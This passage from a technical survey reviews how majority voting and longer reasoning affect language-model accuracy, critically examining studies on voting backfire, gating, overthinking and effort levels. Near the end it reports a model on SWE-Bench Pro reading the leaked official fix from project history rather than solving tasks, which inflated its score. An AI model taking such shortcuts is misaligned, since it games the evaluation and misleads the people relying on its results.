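With two possible answers, the ceiling is the share of questions on which *q* is above one half, plus half the share on which *q* is exactly one half. Single-sample accuracy can be above or below this ceiling.

A developer can check whether voting has room to improve accuracy without running a large vote. Liu proposes asking the model each question twice, on questions with known answers, and counting how many pairs have exactly one right answer and how many have two wrong ones. If the first kind is more than twice as common as the second, a vote of three is sure to beat a single sample. The first invented benchmark meets this condition, with shares of 48% and 16%. The other two do not, with shares of 0% and 40% on the second and about 27% each on the third. Liu tried the method on two yes-or-no language benchmarks,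 QNLI and QQP, and established gains of more than half a percentage point in some settings. One model with lower single-sample accuracy overtook another after voting.

### When wrong answers scatter

Majority voting hurts when there are only two possible answers and the model is right less than half the time. If wrong answers can differ from one another, voting can help even below that accuracy, because the right answer needs only more votes than any single wrong one.

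Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, give an example with 20 stored answers to one question, of which eight are right. A program draws nine at random and takes a vote. A single draw would be right 40% of the time. If the 12 wrong answers are all the same, the right answer needs at least five of the nine votes, and it wins only 20.5% of the time. If the 12 wrong answers are all different, none of them can get more than one vote, so two right answers are enough to win. Nine draws almost always include at least two, and the vote is right 97.8% of the time.

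Real answers lie between these extremes. Gui and colleagues compared the accuracy of nine-sample votes with a stricter score that counts a question as correct only if more than half of the samples are right. Across 104 combinations of reasoning model and benchmark, the vote scored higher by a median of 5.8 points. The difference comes from questions on which the right answer won without a majority.

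A model's errors are more likely to concentrate on one wrong answer in multiple-choice questions than in open-ended mathematics. A question with four options has only three wrong answers, usually written to look plausible, whereas mistakes in open-ended mathematics can lead to dozens of different numbers.

As votes are added, the majority vote converges on the model's most likely answer, however many answers are possible and however low that answer's probability is. Accuracy on a benchmark therefore approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is right. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* by drawing a very large number of samples to find each question's most likely answer. As they raised the number of votes, the share of questions on which the vote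 picked that answer approached 100%, and accuracy rose with it.

### How quickly the vote settles

The number of samples needed for a question depends on the gap in probability between its two most likely answers. Li and colleagues derive a threshold from a standard statistical test. With *N* samples, one can be about 95% confident that the leading answer is truly the most likely one if its vote share exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.16/√*N*. The required lead is 37 percentage points with 10 samples and 18 with 40. A gap of *g* therefore needs about (1.16/*g*)² samples, so halving the gap quadruples the number.

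When two answers take nearly all the votes, the formula gives only about half the samples needed, because it treats the two shares as independent even though a vote for one is a vote against the other. For a yes-or-no question with *q* = 0.6, the gap is 0.2 and the formula gives 34 samples, but a majority vote over 34 samples picks the right answer only about 88% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 67 samples, or more than 1,000 if the gap is 0.05.

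Sampling temperature affects both the accuracy that voting eventually reaches and the number of samples it needs to get there. When Li and colleagues raised the temperature, single samples became less accurate, but the eventual accuracy of voting rose and was often best near a temperature of 1.0. Higher temperatures also spread the answers out, so the vote needed more samples to settle, and lower temperatures worked better when there were few samples. A curve that flattens early may therefore reflect a low temperature as much as the limits of the model.

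### Backfire on hard science questions

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting lowers the chance of a right answer. Two small models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered all 198 GPQA Diamond questions at least 64 times each at a temperature of 0.7. To estimate the accuracy of smaller votes, Bahuguna drew up to 2,000 random subsets of each size from these answers and averaged the results. Voting backfires on a question if a majority vote over 64 samples is less likely to be right than one sample.

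| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that backfired | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Overall accuracy, one sample | 0.342 | 0.273 |
| Overall accuracy, 64 votes | 0.369 | 0.313 |
| Largest loss on one question (points) | 47 | 46 |
| Largest gain on one question (points) | 66 | 70 |
| Backfire in chemistry (93 questions) | 66.7% | 68.8% |
| Backfire in physics (86 questions) | 50.0% | 67.4% |
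| Backfire in biology (19 questions) | 36.8% | 42.1% |

Hindsight is unlikely to explain the backfire rates. Bahuguna looked at 47 of the questions first and publicly predicted a rate of at least 33% for the other 151. The rates on those 151 were 60.3% for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama.

Overall accuracy rose even though voting lowered accuracy on most questions, because the losses were smaller than the gains. Voting can't lower accuracy on a question by more than the model's original chance of getting it right, which is small on a hard question. In an invented set of ten questions, the model is right 15% of the time on six of them and favours a wrong answer, so a large vote lowers its accuracy on each from 15% to 0%. On the other four it is right 60% of the time, and the vote raises its accuracy on each to 100%. The backfire rate is 60%, but the six questions lose 90 points in total and the four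 gain 160, so average accuracy rises from 33% to 40%.

The backfire rate counts a loss of one point the same as a loss of 47. Overall accuracy is a better measure for someone who wants as many right answers as possible, and by that measure voting helped a little. Qwen gained 2.7 points, or about five questions out of 198, for 64 times as much generated text. All of that gain came from the 47 questions that Bahuguna looked at first, which were easier. Accuracy on those rose from about 0.42 to 0.53, while accuracy on the other 151 was 0.318 with either one sample or 64. Llama's gain held up on the 151 questions, but Llama started close to the 25% that random guessing would score, so its backfire rate is weaker evidence about models that know the subject.

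### Two gates that did not work

A system could avoid backfire if it knew which questions to vote on. Bahuguna calculated how accurate such a system could be by using the known answers to pick the best number of samples, from 1 to 64, for each question. Accuracy would have reached 0.486 for Qwen and 0.440 for Llama, but these figures are too high because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose the number and to measure the result. After correcting for this, Bahuguna estimates that perfect choices would beat a single sample by 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama, still several times the gain from plain voting.

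Bahuguna then tested two gates, which are rules that decide from a few samples whether to continue to a full vote. The agreement gate takes eight samples and returns their most frequent answer if at least six agree. Otherwise it goes on to a vote of 64. Its accuracy was 0.368 for Qwen and 0.312 for Llama, about a tenth of a point below using a vote of 64 on every question. It used fewer samples, averaging 40 for Qwen and 46 for Llama, but a plain vote of 32 used fewer still and came within a point of the gate's accuracy. None of the 22 settings that Bahuguna tried clearly beat the full vote.

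Agreement among samples was a poor guide to correctness on these questions. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed (59 questions), the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. When at least three quarters of Llama's samples agreed (35 questions), the most common answer was right 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than when fewer than half agreed.

The entropy gate uses the model's uncertainty about each token. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one token and high when it spreads the probability over many. The gate takes four samples, averages the entropy over all their tokens, and continues to 64 votes only if the average is above a threshold. On the 151 questions, the gate scored 0.318 for Qwen, the same as one sample or 64, and 0.305 for Llama, the same as 64 votes. Bahuguna chose the threshold on those same questions, which should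 have raised the gate's scores.

The entropy gate failed because it was measuring how predictable the prose was. Qwen's answers averaged 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer letter, and excluding that letter changed the average entropy only from 0.2232 to 0.2237.

Measuring confidence at the answer letter did not solve the problem. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the model typically favored its chosen letter over the next best option by odds of hundreds of millions to one. Once a model's reasoning has led to a letter, the model writes it with near certainty, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Bahuguna did not build a gate on this signal, but it did not distinguish between right and wrong answers to the same question.

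In the first version of the paper, Bahuguna blamed the failure of both gates on confidence that doesn't track correctness. Bahuguna has since withdrawn that as a general explanation and leaves the agreement gate's failure as an open problem. Other rules for stopping early, covered in a later section, do save a lot of computation on easier benchmarks.

### Voting on reasoning models

Bahuguna could not extend the test to reasoning models on a small budget for paid online services. One model was unavailable, MiniMax-M2.7 gave an answer only 65% of the time even with a limit of 16,384 tokens, and Qwen3.5-9B gave none within 4,096 tokens.

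In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran open models instead. Two of them, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, can answer with reasoning on or off, so the two modes can be compared on the same parameters. Althoubi drew eight samples per question on five benchmarks and added other models for comparison, for a total of 74,944 samples.

Reasoning made wrong answers more alike, which on its own should make voting worse, since matching errors can outvote the right answer. On MATH-500, two wrong answers from Qwen3-8B to the same question matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. On GPQA Diamond, the rates were 77% and 65%. The rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons of model and benchmark.

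Reasoning also left fewer questions on which matching errors could matter. Althoubi counted the questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right. With reasoning on, the share of such questions fell from 47% to 34% for Qwen3-8B on GPQA Diamond, and from 37% to 14% on average over the ten comparisons. On these questions, the vote found the right answer 9.8% of the time for models with reasoning and 14.4% for models without it. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance.

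Majority voting appears to help reasoning models less than other models, mostly because of a ceiling effect. On MATH-500, eight samples added 1.1 percentage points for the four reasoning models and 3.5 for the four others. But the reasoning models started at about 95% to 96% accuracy and the others at 84% to 90%, and voting removed a quarter of the remaining errors in both groups. On the other four benchmarks, which were harder for these models, it removed 16% of errors for the reasoning models and 9% for the others. Voting still works on reasoning models, but each extra sample is a long chain of reasoning, and there are fewer errors left to correct.

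Althoubi suggests that concentrated errors explain why agreement failed as a gate in Bahuguna's study. Althoubi's measurements are consistent with this, since agreement predicted correctness slightly better for both Qwen3 models with reasoning off than with it on. But this can only be part of the explanation, because neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to confident answers, but none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark was significantly better than a plain vote.

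*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) shows this ceiling in tests of three open reasoning models on 150 recent competition problems, including AIME 2026. A majority vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 samples in only 43% of cases, so no method of choosing among the samples could have found it in the other 57%.

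Ma and Zhang then drew eight more answers from the same model and replaced the vote's answer if enough of the new ones agreed on a different one. This rarely changed anything when five or six of the eight had to agree, and never did when seven or eight had to. It worked better to have the model write programs and run them. When at least six of eight programs had to agree, they corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and made no right ones wrong. A program can produce an answer that the model's written reasoning never reached, whereas more samples of the same kind mostly repeat earlier answers.

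### How many samples helped in practice

Early results made large votes look attractive. Wang, Wei and colleagues tested self-consistency in 2022 on models much weaker than today's. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% with one chain of thought to 74.4% with a majority vote over 40. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which reports these figures, puts the point of diminishing returns at about 40 samples. It also describes accuracy as rising monotonically with the number of samples, but this is not true of questions where the model's most common answer is wrong.

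Newer small models without long reasoning show a similar but gentler curve. Li and colleagues took majority votes over 10, 20 and 40 samples and averaged the results over ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. Qwen2.5-1.5B still gained 2 points between 20 and 40 samples on MATH, where it gets most problems wrong. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already scored 90.8% on GSM8K with 10 samples, gained only 0.2 points there between 20 and 40.

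The strongest models have little left to gain on these older benchmarks. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with up to 20 samples and Gemini 2.5 Pro with up to 15. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, taking 20 samples used about 20 times as many tokens and improved Flash-Lite's accuracy by 0.4 points, or one question out of 250. On MATH-500, Flash-Lite's accuracy rose until about 10 samples and fell slightly beyond 15. Pro's accuracy rose from 98% with one sample to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15.

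Loo concludes that too many samples can harm a strong model, but the evidence is thin. The decline was small enough that a change in the answers to one or two of the 250 questions could produce it. The experiment also used a second model, instead of a vote, to read all the answers and pick the one it judged most consistent. That model can make mistakes, perhaps more of them when it has 20 answers to read. Counting final answers avoids this problem, and Althoubi found that plain voting made answers worse on at most 0.2% of the questions that a model mostly got right. The finding that Gemini gained little is more reliable than the finding that it got worse.

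Accuracy gains from voting level off early for reasoning models, even on harder benchmarks that leave more room for improvement. Gui and colleagues used 80 stored answers per question to calculate the exact average accuracy of votes of different sizes. Their main test used 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions on 285 subjects. Going from 9 to 17 samples per vote added 0.25 percentage points, or nine questions, for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b it added between 0.19 and 0.56 points, depending on the reasoning effort. The samples average about the same length in both votes, so the larger vote uses nearly twice the energy per query. By comparison, raising gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to high added 8.6 points to the accuracy of a nine-sample vote.

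The next table shows the curves. A curve counts as flat if doubling or nearly doubling the number of samples adds about half a point or less.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy (%) and number of samples | Where the curve flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | PaLM-540B | 56.5 with 1, 74.4 with 40 | About 40 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 65.4 with 10, 67.2 with 20, 68.2 with 40 | Still rising at 40 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90.8 with 10, 91.2 with 20, 91.4 with 40 | About 10 |
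| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.4 with 10, 34.5 with 20, 36.5 with 40 | Still rising at 40 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 with 10, 50.7 with 20, 51.8 with 40 | Still rising at 40 |
| MATH-500 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Highest with about 10 | About 10 |
| MATH-500 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 with 1, 99.2 with 3, 99.6 with 15 | About 3 |
| MATH-500 | Four open reasoning models | 1.1 points gained from 1 to 8 | Unknown, as the test stopped at 8 |
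| HotpotQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.4 points gained from 1 to 20 | No clear gain at all |
| SuperGPQA | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 65.95 with 9, 66.20 with 17 | 9 or fewer |
| SuperGPQA | gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 47.66 with 9, 47.85 with 17 | 9 or fewer |
| SuperGPQA | gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 39.07 with 9, 39.63 with 17 | About 9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2 with 1, 36.2 with 32, 36.9 with 64 | About 9, with later gains of about one question |
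| GPQA Diamond | Llama-3-8B | 27.3 with 1, 30.3 with 32, 31.3 with 64 | Slow rise up to 64 |

Low accuracy alone does not make a large vote worthwhile. Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH and gpt-oss-20b on SuperGPQA both get most questions wrong, but only Qwen2.5-1.5B keeps improving with more samples. The likely reason is that wrong answers to open-ended problems vary widely, so the right answer can win with more samples, while wrong multiple-choice answers concentrate on a few options. Li and colleagues' averages include low-temperature runs, which makes it harder to tell exactly where the curves level off. Jin and colleagues' energy comparison, covered later in this report, uses five samples, a point where several of these curves are still rising steeply.

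Even when a benchmark's overall accuracy keeps rising with more votes, most of its questions stopped benefiting long before. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, generated 256 answers per question with four models on seven benchmarks and estimated accuracy for every vote size up to 128. They stopped at 128 because, by then, doubling the number of samples changed accuracy by less than a percentage point in most of the 28 model-benchmark pairs. On most individual questions, the model was always right, always wrong, right more often as votes were added, or wrong more often as votes were added.

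A benchmark's overall accuracy keeps rising because the vote is slowly becoming right on some questions. Those questions raise the best vote size for the whole benchmark, and every other question then gets the same number of samples. For each question, Wang, Zhang and Wang divided the number of samples it needed to reach its own best accuracy by the benchmark's best number. The average ratio was at most 0.50 in all 28 combinations. For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 it was 0.06, so the average question needed about one sixteenth of the samples it received.

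These ratios probably exaggerate the waste. The best vote size is the smallest one that reaches the highest accuracy, even if the last 50 samples added only a hundredth of a point, so a developer who accepted slightly lower accuracy could use far fewer samples. The ratios also count a question that the model never gets right as needing one sample, which is sensible for saving energy, but no number of samples would have answered it correctly.

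## How far does accuracy rise as a model reasons for longer?

Accuracy usually rises steeply over the first few thousand reasoning tokens and much more slowly after that. On competition mathematics, two open models with 32 billion parameters came within two points of their best accuracy by 8,000 tokens. Leading models in late 2026 often gain little above the high effort setting, although they still improve at the highest setting on some hard tasks. Models sometimes abandon a right answer when they keep reasoning, but in the most careful test this happened in only about 3% of chains. Many curves that seem to show accuracy falling with length compare easy questions with hard ones.

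### Budget forcing

To measure the effect of length, researchers have to control it, usually with budget forcing. This method, from s1, ends long chains early and prolongs short ones by inserting "Wait". With a budget of 8,000 tokens, the model answers after about 8,000 tokens whether its chain would have ended at 3,000 or run to 12,000.

A budget-forcing curve combines the effects of two different interventions, cutting reasoning chains short and prolonging finished ones. At small budgets, accuracy rises with the budget because the software interrupts fewer chains too early. At large budgets, most chains have already finished, and the curve mainly measures how accuracy changes when the model has to continue past the point where it would have stopped.

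### Three curves that look alike

Researchers plot accuracy against reasoning length in three ways, and the same model can produce a falling curve, a rising curve, and a curve that rises and then falls. Suppose a model answers six easy questions correctly after 2,000 tokens each, and gets two of four hard questions right after 8,000 tokens each. If we group the questions by how long the model reasoned, accuracy falls with length, from 100% to 50%. If the software cuts off every chain at 2,000 tokens, the model gets only one hard question right, so raising the limit to 8,000 tokens increases accuracy across all ten questions from 70% to 80%. If the software instead makes every chain continue to 16,000 tokens, the model abandons one of its right answers and accuracy drops back to 70%.

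| Reasoning tokens | Accuracy under a cap | Accuracy of the chains that ended at this length | Accuracy when every chain must reach this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| 8,000 | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| 16,000 | 80% | No chains | 70% |

Accuracy under a cap is measured on the same ten questions in every row. It levels off once every chain has finished, because raising the cap further doesn't affect a finished chain.

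Sorting reasoning chains by their natural length compares different questions, because hard questions take longer. Accuracy therefore drops from 100% to 50% as the chains get longer, although no answer got worse.

Only the last column tests whether a model should keep reasoning after it would have stopped. Accuracy does fall from 80% to 70%, but that drop is not evidence about chains that the model ends on its own.

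### Forced budgets up to 16,000 tokens

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, applied budget forcing to s1-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They tested budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens, in steps of 500, on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They also used MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond.

| Budget (tokens) | DeepSeek-R1-32B on AIME (%) | s1-32B on AIME (%) | DeepSeek-R1-32B on GPQA Diamond (%) |
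|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8 | 33.2 | 41.4 |
| 4,000 | 46.5 | 41.8 | 48.2 |
| 6,000 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 52.5 |
| 8,000 | 53.8 | 47.1 | 54.8 |
| 12,000 | 55.8 | 47.6 | 54.9 |
| 16,000 | 54.9 | 45.8 | 53.1 |

Marginal utility here is the change in accuracy when the budget grows by 500 tokens. For DeepSeek-R1-32B on AIME, it averaged 3.2 points between 500 and 2,000 tokens and 0.9 between 4,000 and 8,000. The accuracies in the table imply a gain of about 0.25 points per 500 tokens between 8,000 and 12,000, and a loss of about 0.1 after that. Harder problems needed more tokens. On MATH-500, the best budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems (Level 1) and 7,500 for the hardest (Level 5).

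Zhou, Ling and colleagues also counted how often answers changed from wrong to right (helpful changes) and from right to wrong (harmful changes) between one token budget and the next. They report that harmful changes overtake helpful ones at about 7,000 tokens for DeepSeek-R1-32B, with 60 harmful and 55 helpful, and at about 5,000 for s1-32B. By 12,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-32B had 79 harmful changes and 24 helpful ones. They read 80 of the harmful changes and found that in 54, the model explicitly reconsidered a right answer and rejected it. In 16, it tried another valid method and made a mistake, and in 10 the text had become repetitive.

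The 7,000-token crossover is unreliable because it conflicts with the rest of the paper. If harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones from 7,000 tokens on, accuracy would fall, but on AIME it rose by two points between 8,000 and 12,000. Each count is supposed to include all changes from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, so it cannot grow as the starting budget rises. Yet the harmful count grows from 31 to 83. Starting from 1,000 tokens, helpful changes exceed harmful ones by 111, although there are only 60 problems to correct.

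The accuracy figures are more plausible, and they suggest that accuracy levels off between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens. They do not establish that it then falls, because DeepSeek-R1-32B's decline on AIME after 12,000 tokens is 0.9 points, and one problem out of 60 is worth 1.7.

To check that budget forcing had not created the effect, Zhou, Ling and colleagues let DeepSeek-R1-32B finish naturally on 560 problems. Chains shorter than 4,000 tokens were right 71.9% of the time, and those longer than 12,000 were right 44.7%. They take this to confirm overthinking, but they sorted the chains by natural length, which is what misled in the invented example. Of the chains longer than 8,000 tokens, 78% came from problems at the level of MATH-500's two hardest grades. The accuracies are also surprisingly low. They work out to about 309 right answers, which is at most 62% on MATH-500, whereas the reasoning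 models in Althoubi's tests scored about 95%.

### Questions lost at larger caps

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond at seven token caps, doubling from 64 to 4,096. They did not force an answer or add "Wait", and they counted answers that the cap cut off as wrong. They then looked for questions that a model got right at one cap and wrong at a larger one.

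Models sometimes answered a question correctly under a smaller token cap but incorrectly under a larger one. On GSM8K, this happened on 3.6% of questions for gpt-oss-20b and 11.7% for Qwen3-32B. On MATH-500, it happened on 10.6% for Llama-3.3 70B. The rates were highest on GPQA Diamond, at 23.2% for Llama-3.3 70B and 25.8% for Llama-3 8B. Some of these losses came from answers that the larger cap cut off. When Guedes de Souza and Panisson counted only finished answers, the rate fell to 3.3% for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K and 19.1% for Llama-3 8B on GPQA Diamond, but it fell only from 10.6% to 10.3% for Llama-3.3 70B on MATH-500. They conclude that the remaining losses are due to overthinking.

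A more likely explanation is that the same model gave different answers on different runs. A cap only stops generation, so if a model finishes after 900 tokens under a cap of 1,024, raising the cap to 2,048 does not make it reason for longer. The experiment ran at temperature 0, where repeated runs should match, but servers often produce different texts even then. Qwen3-32B finished some questions under one cap but ran out of tokens on them under a larger one, which is possible only if the two texts differed.

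Chance alone can produce many such losses when each question has seven runs. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly at every cap, there is a 94% probability that at least one right answer comes before a wrong one. Random variation would also explain why the affected questions differed between models. On each benchmark, 86% to 94% of the affected questions showed a loss in only one of the four models.

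The experiment is better evidence about the steep part of the curve. The accuracy of gpt-oss-20b on GSM8K rose from 48.6% with a 256-token cap to 92.3% at 1,024 tokens, and then only to 94.9% at 4,096. Harder benchmarks need larger caps, partly because a model has to finish its answer before it can score. With a 4,096-token cap, Qwen3-32B still gave no answer to 59.7% of GPQA Diamond questions.

### Right answers in the middle of a chain

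Another approach is to look inside a single chain. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) split each chain at its line breaks and made the model answer after every line from the reasoning up to that point. When a chain reaches a right answer and continues, they call it verbose overthinking if the final answer is still right and harmful overthinking if it is wrong.

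| | Qwen3, GPQA | Qwen3, AIME 2025 | InternS1, GPQA | InternS1, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no reasoning (%) | 37.0 | 25.0 | 37.3 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy with the full chain (%) | 55.8 | 58.3 | 64.4 | 38.9 |
| Accuracy if each chain stops at its first right answer (%) | 77.9 | 91.7 | 84.7 | 72.2 |
| Harmful overthinking (% of questions) | 22.1 | 33.3 | 20.3 | 33.3 |

The third row requires the answer key, so no real system could reach it. It also overstates what the models had worked out, because a forced answer can be right by luck. Qwen3's chains on GPQA averaged about 125 lines, so the model had about 125 chances to name the right one of four letters. Five random guesses would include the right letter 76% of the time.

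Caldarella and colleagues argue against this explanation. On their image-based benchmarks, harmful overthinking affected 24% of the solved free-form questions but only 11% of the multiple-choice ones, where lucky guesses are easier. This is a fair point, although the two groups contained different questions, which may have differed in difficulty. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain the AIME rates, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. But a model can reach the right number before it has a reason to prefer it, for example while listing candidates, and if it is forced to answer then, the question counts as solved.

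### The selection effect

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) distinguishes reasoning chains that get worse from those that only take longer. At any point in a chain, stopping raises accuracy only if the model's current answer is more likely to be right than the final answer it would reach by continuing.

Many curves show something else, the accuracy of the chains that are still unfinished at each length. Suppose ten chains are unfinished at 2,000 tokens, and seven would give a right answer if stopped. Five of them then finish, all with right answers. Of the other five, two would have been right at 2,000 tokens and three are right at 4,000. Accuracy among unfinished chains has fallen from 70% to 60%, although the five chains that continued improved from 40% to 60%. Zhou, Rong and Lin split the change between two lengths *T* and *T′* into two parts:

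change among unfinished chains = [accuracy at *T′* − accuracy at *T*, for the chains that reach *T′*] + [accuracy at *T* of the chains that reach *T′* − accuracy at *T* of all chains that reach *T*]

The first bracket measures the effect of longer reasoning on the same chains' answers, which is +20 points in the example. The second measures the selection effect, −30 points, which arises because easy questions finish first.

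They measured both parts on small reasoning models. Each model generated one chain per problem, up to 4,096 tokens. Every 512 tokens, the software copied the chain, ended the copy's reasoning and prompted it for an answer, while the original continued. The table gives changes in accuracy between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, except in the last row, which covers 4,096 to 16,384.

| Model | Problems | Change among unfinished chains (points) | Change in the same chains (points) | Selection effect (points) |
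|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500 | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH-500 | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH-500 | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | MATH-500 | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | MATH-500 | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | OlympiadBench | −4.4 | +7.3 | −11.7 |
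| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500, longer budget | −28.6 | +7.9 | −36.5 |

Any drop in the accuracy of unfinished chains came from selection, since the chains that kept going improved in every row. The improvement is least certain at the longer budget, where its 95% interval runs from −4.4 to +21.8 points.

### Which claims of overthinking survive

Models sometimes lose right answers as they reason for longer, but the losses are small. Zhou, Rong and Lin took 379 chains in which the 1.5-billion-parameter model had reached a right answer by 2,048 tokens, and generated four new continuations from each. The continuations were wrong 3.6% of the time, and for 348 of the chains, all four kept the right answer. In a separate test with eight chains for each of 367 problems, 3.4% of chains were right early and wrong at the end, and ten problems accounted for 40% of these chains. The other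 models had rates of about 2% to 4%.

These rates are far below the 20% to 33% that Caldarella and colleagues found. Part of the gap may come from method, since Caldarella and colleagues checked after every line, while Zhou, Rong and Lin checked every 512 tokens and counted only chains that were right by 2,048 tokens. In one set of 240 chains, checking every 256 tokens found seven losses, compared with five when checking every 512 or 1,024 tokens. Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since the rate was only 3.8% on OlympiadBench, where the model ended with the right answer less than half the time.

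A forced answer can also differ from the one the model would reach if it kept reasoning. At 90 points where the model had a right answer, Zhou, Rong and Lin inserted a sentence falsely correcting it to a wrong one. The model was then right only 32.2% of the time when made to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue, compared with 94.4% without the false correction.

On these models and benchmarks, longer natural reasoning does not make answers worse on average. Some chains change a right answer to a wrong one, but the chains still running fix more mistakes than they introduce. A rule that used the answer key to stop each chain at its best point raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 for the 7-billion-parameter one. It also saved 39% of the tokens, which supports the claim that models generate a lot of redundant reasoning. A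 later section covers whether a system can recognise redundant reasoning without an answer key.

Zhou, Rong and Lin did not test forcing a finished chain to continue. The selection effect cannot explain the small declines beyond 12,000 tokens in the forced-budget table, because every budget there covers the same questions. Those declines may be real, but the evidence for them is weak. Zhou, Rong and Lin tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and there is little evidence yet about larger models or subjects other than mathematics.

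### Reasoning effort in recent models

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes different ways that developers build effort levels into commercial models. The gpt-oss models learn to follow an effort keyword in their instructions. Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained its open model Kimi K3 with a penalty for reasoning chains that exceed a token budget. An effort level is therefore not a fixed number of tokens, and the same label can mean different things in different models. A higher level may also change the method of reasoning as well as its length.

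Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at five levels on its Intelligence Index, a combined score for knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The figures come from its *GPT-6 Astra* page, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Effort | Index score | Output tokens for the whole index (millions) | Points per extra million tokens |
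|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 | – |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 | 1.14 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 | 0.41 |
| Extra-high | 55 | 32.3 | 0 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 | 0.09 |

Raising the effort setting from low to medium added nine points of accuracy and used 7.9 million more tokens, while raising it from high to max added two points and used 28.7 million more. OpenAI has since replaced this model with GPT-6.2 Astra.

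Whether more reasoning effort raises a model's score can depend on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two kinds of software on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover. With the standard software, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down, and its score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at max. With software that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves, the model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level, including with reasoning off.

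Higher effort also made the games cheaper to run. With the standard software, the cost fell from $48,090 at medium effort to $26,098 at max. This is probably because a model that works out the rules sooner wastes fewer moves, and each move requires processing the history again. In a task with many steps, more reasoning per step does not necessarily increase total computation.

Sun and colleagues compared effort levels for eight models on AIME 2026 and GPQA Diamond, with ten attempts per AIME problem and four per GPQA question. Most models' accuracy rose a lot up to high effort and little beyond it. Models also failed at higher effort on some questions they had solved at lower effort. When Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines, went from low to medium effort on GPQA Diamond, it gained 21 questions and lost five. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, GPT-5.6-sol lost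 eight tasks and gained five between high and extra-high effort. Sun and colleagues ran another benchmark four times and found that such losses occurred about as often as expected by chance, so they are not evidence that extra effort harms particular tasks.

Some of the apparent accuracy gain from higher reasoning effort can come from models finding the answer instead of working it out. SWE-Bench Pro asks agents to fix real software, and its original version left the official fix in the project's history. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort, while its success rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model solved 59.1% of tasks at both levels. The comparison is rough because it covers only 44 tasks.

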